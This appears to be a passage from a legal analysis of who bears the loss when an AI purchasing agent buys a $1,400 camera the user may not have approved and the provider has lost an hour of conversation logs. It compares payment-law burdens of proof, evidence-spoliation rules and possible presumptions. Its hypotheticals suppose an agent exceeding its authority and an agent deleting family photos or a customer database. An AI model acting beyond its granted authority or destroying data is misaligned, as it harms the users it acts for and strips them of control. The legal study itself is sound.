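Courts can also consider ordinary signatures and timestamps, but the party relying on them has to persuade the court that they are reliable. A signature on a purchase mandate counts as qualified only if it meets the regulation's requirements for the certificate and the signing device. Qualified signatures may become more common, because EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets that let people create them for free for personal use.

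### Who must prove that a payment was authorized

In an ordinary civil case, the party making a claim must show that the facts supporting it are more likely true than not. A shop that sues a user for the price must prove that the agent had actual or apparent authority. A user who sues the provider must prove that the agent disobeyed. Payment laws put more of the burden on banks and card issuers.

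| Law | What the bank or issuer must prove | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act (US debit cards and transfers) | That the payment was authorized, or that the conditions for making the user pay were met | "to show that the electronic fund transfer was authorized" |
| Truth in Lending Act (US credit cards) | That the use was authorized, or that the conditions for making the user pay were met | "to show that the use was authorized" |
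| UCC Article 4A (US wires and business payments) | If the order wasn't authorized, that the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | "the bank proves"; for the exception, "the customer proves" |
| Payment Services Directive (EU) | That the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault | a record of use is "in itself not necessarily" sufficient |

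Suppose the camera buyer paid by debit card and disputes the charge with the bank. The bank must prove authorization, but the legal definition of an unauthorized payment can matter more than the burden of proof. If a court agrees with Goodwin that the user had furnished the card to the provider, the bank can win by proving that the user did so. It may not need the 2:15 message, even if the user never approved this camera. If the court disagrees, the bank needs evidence from a log it never controlled.

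Under the Truth in Lending Act, a card issuer that sues to enforce liability bears the burden of proof. A cardholder who has already paid and sues for a refund may not benefit from this rule. The issuer can also rely on apparent authority, so it may not need the 2:15 message.

A business customer has less protection under Article 4A. Once the bank proves that it followed the security procedure, the burden of proof shifts to the customer. A customer that gave its agent a signing key can't meet that burden, so a missing conversation log would rarely change the result.

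The European rule gives the least weight to a bank's own records. If the user denies authorizing a payment, proof that someone used the right codes doesn't necessarily show that the user consented. The bank must also produce supporting evidence if it alleges fraud or gross negligence. The UK has the same rule for payments, but that rule is hard to reconcile with the UK's general presumption that computers work correctly.

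### Lost and withheld evidence

Courts have long been willing to draw conclusions against a party that fails to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The court told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it was of the finest quality.

US federal courts have less freedom to do this with electronic evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information it should have kept for litigation that was under way or that it should have expected, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. It can presume that the information was unfavorable only if the party acted "with the intent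 to deprive another party of the information's use".

Suppose the provider loses the log from 2:00 to 3:00 while moving data to a new server. If the loss happened the day after the purchase and the user complained a week later, Rule 37(e) probably offers no remedy, because the provider had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If the user had complained and threatened to sue before the loss, the court could bar the provider from presenting evidence about the missing messages. But the court couldn't presume that the log contained no approval, even if the provider had been grossly careless.

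The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

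The camera buyer couldn't use the directive because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A parent whose agent deleted the family photos might qualify, but a firm whose agent deleted a customer database would not.

The disclosure duty also covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A provider that never kept a log, or lost it, may therefore avoid the presumption that applies when a provider refuses to hand one over.

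### A missing hour under three rules

Suppose the log from 2:00 to 3:00 is permanently lost. The 1:50 instruction survives, and the shop's records show the order at 2:20. The user's phone shows that the app was open at 2:12, which fits both accounts. Zhao and colleagues would call it undecidable whether the user approved the purchase. An auditor can stop there and report the gap, but an arbiter has to decide who bears the $1,400.

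The user's testimony is evidence, so an arbiter who finds it convincing can decide for the user without any special rule. The burden of proof matters if the arbiter finds the two accounts equally likely.

| State of the log | User must prove excess | Provider must prove authority | Loss of the log raises a presumption of no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives and shows approval | Provider wins | Provider wins | Provider wins |
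| Survives and shows no approval | User wins | User wins | User wins |
| Lost, with the other evidence balanced | Provider wins | User wins | User wins, if the presumption applies |

**The user must prove that the agent exceeded its authority.** This is the normal rule in a lawsuit against the provider, and the best argument for it is the risk of false claims. Once people learn of the lost hour, anyone who bought something during it can deny approving the purchase. If agents made 2,000 purchases averaging $80, the provider could owe $160,000 and be unable to tell which customers were honest. Users can also protect themselves by saving a copy of the conversation.

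But this rule discourages record-keeping. A provider with no log does as well as one whose log shows approval, and better than one whose log shows no approval. FBT Gibbons warns that a platform that doesn't keep intelligible records may be deciding who will lose disputes that depend on proof. Few users will save a conversation before something goes wrong.

**The provider proves authority.** Under this rule, a provider can't win a close case without a record, so it has a strong reason to keep one. Providers can store approvals cheaply. If the burden fell on users instead, they would have to prove that an approval never existed. Banks still offer debit cards even though Congress gave them a similar burden for debit payments.

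The rule is harsh on a careful provider that loses its records in a fire. It also encourages providers to count doubtful taps as approvals and to keep every conversation for years, which threatens users' privacy. The rule would work better if a separate authorization server recorded the approval, or if the provider had to send the user a copy immediately. A user who received an unexpected approval notice at 2:15 could object before the shop shipped the camera.

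**A lost log raises a presumption against the party that had a duty to keep it.** The argument for this rule is that the party shouldn't benefit from the loss. American employment law has a similar rule. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that if an employer had not kept proper time records, workers could prove their unpaid hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to rebut that evidence. An agent provider could rebut the presumption with another record, such as the model supplier's copy of the conversation.

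How the presumption affects record-keeping depends on what triggers it. If only deliberate destruction triggers it, as under Rule 37(e), the provider keeps the $1,400 and has little reason to pay for backups. If carelessness is enough, the parties have to argue about how a competent company moves its data, and hiring one expert to testify could cost more than the camera.

A presumption that applied to any loss of records within a fixed period, such as two years, would avoid that argument. It would encourage providers to keep backups almost as strongly as making them prove authority would, without requiring them to keep conversations forever. This is probably the best rule for consumer purchases, with an exception for cases where the user asked the provider to delete the conversation.

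These rules all work less well when the user brings the dispute against someone other than the provider. A bank that has to prove authority may bear the loss because an hour of records is missing, even though it never held those records and couldn't have backed them up. FBT Gibbons expects that payment companies facing many such disputes may demand that platforms provide clearer evidence and set tighter limits on agents' authority.
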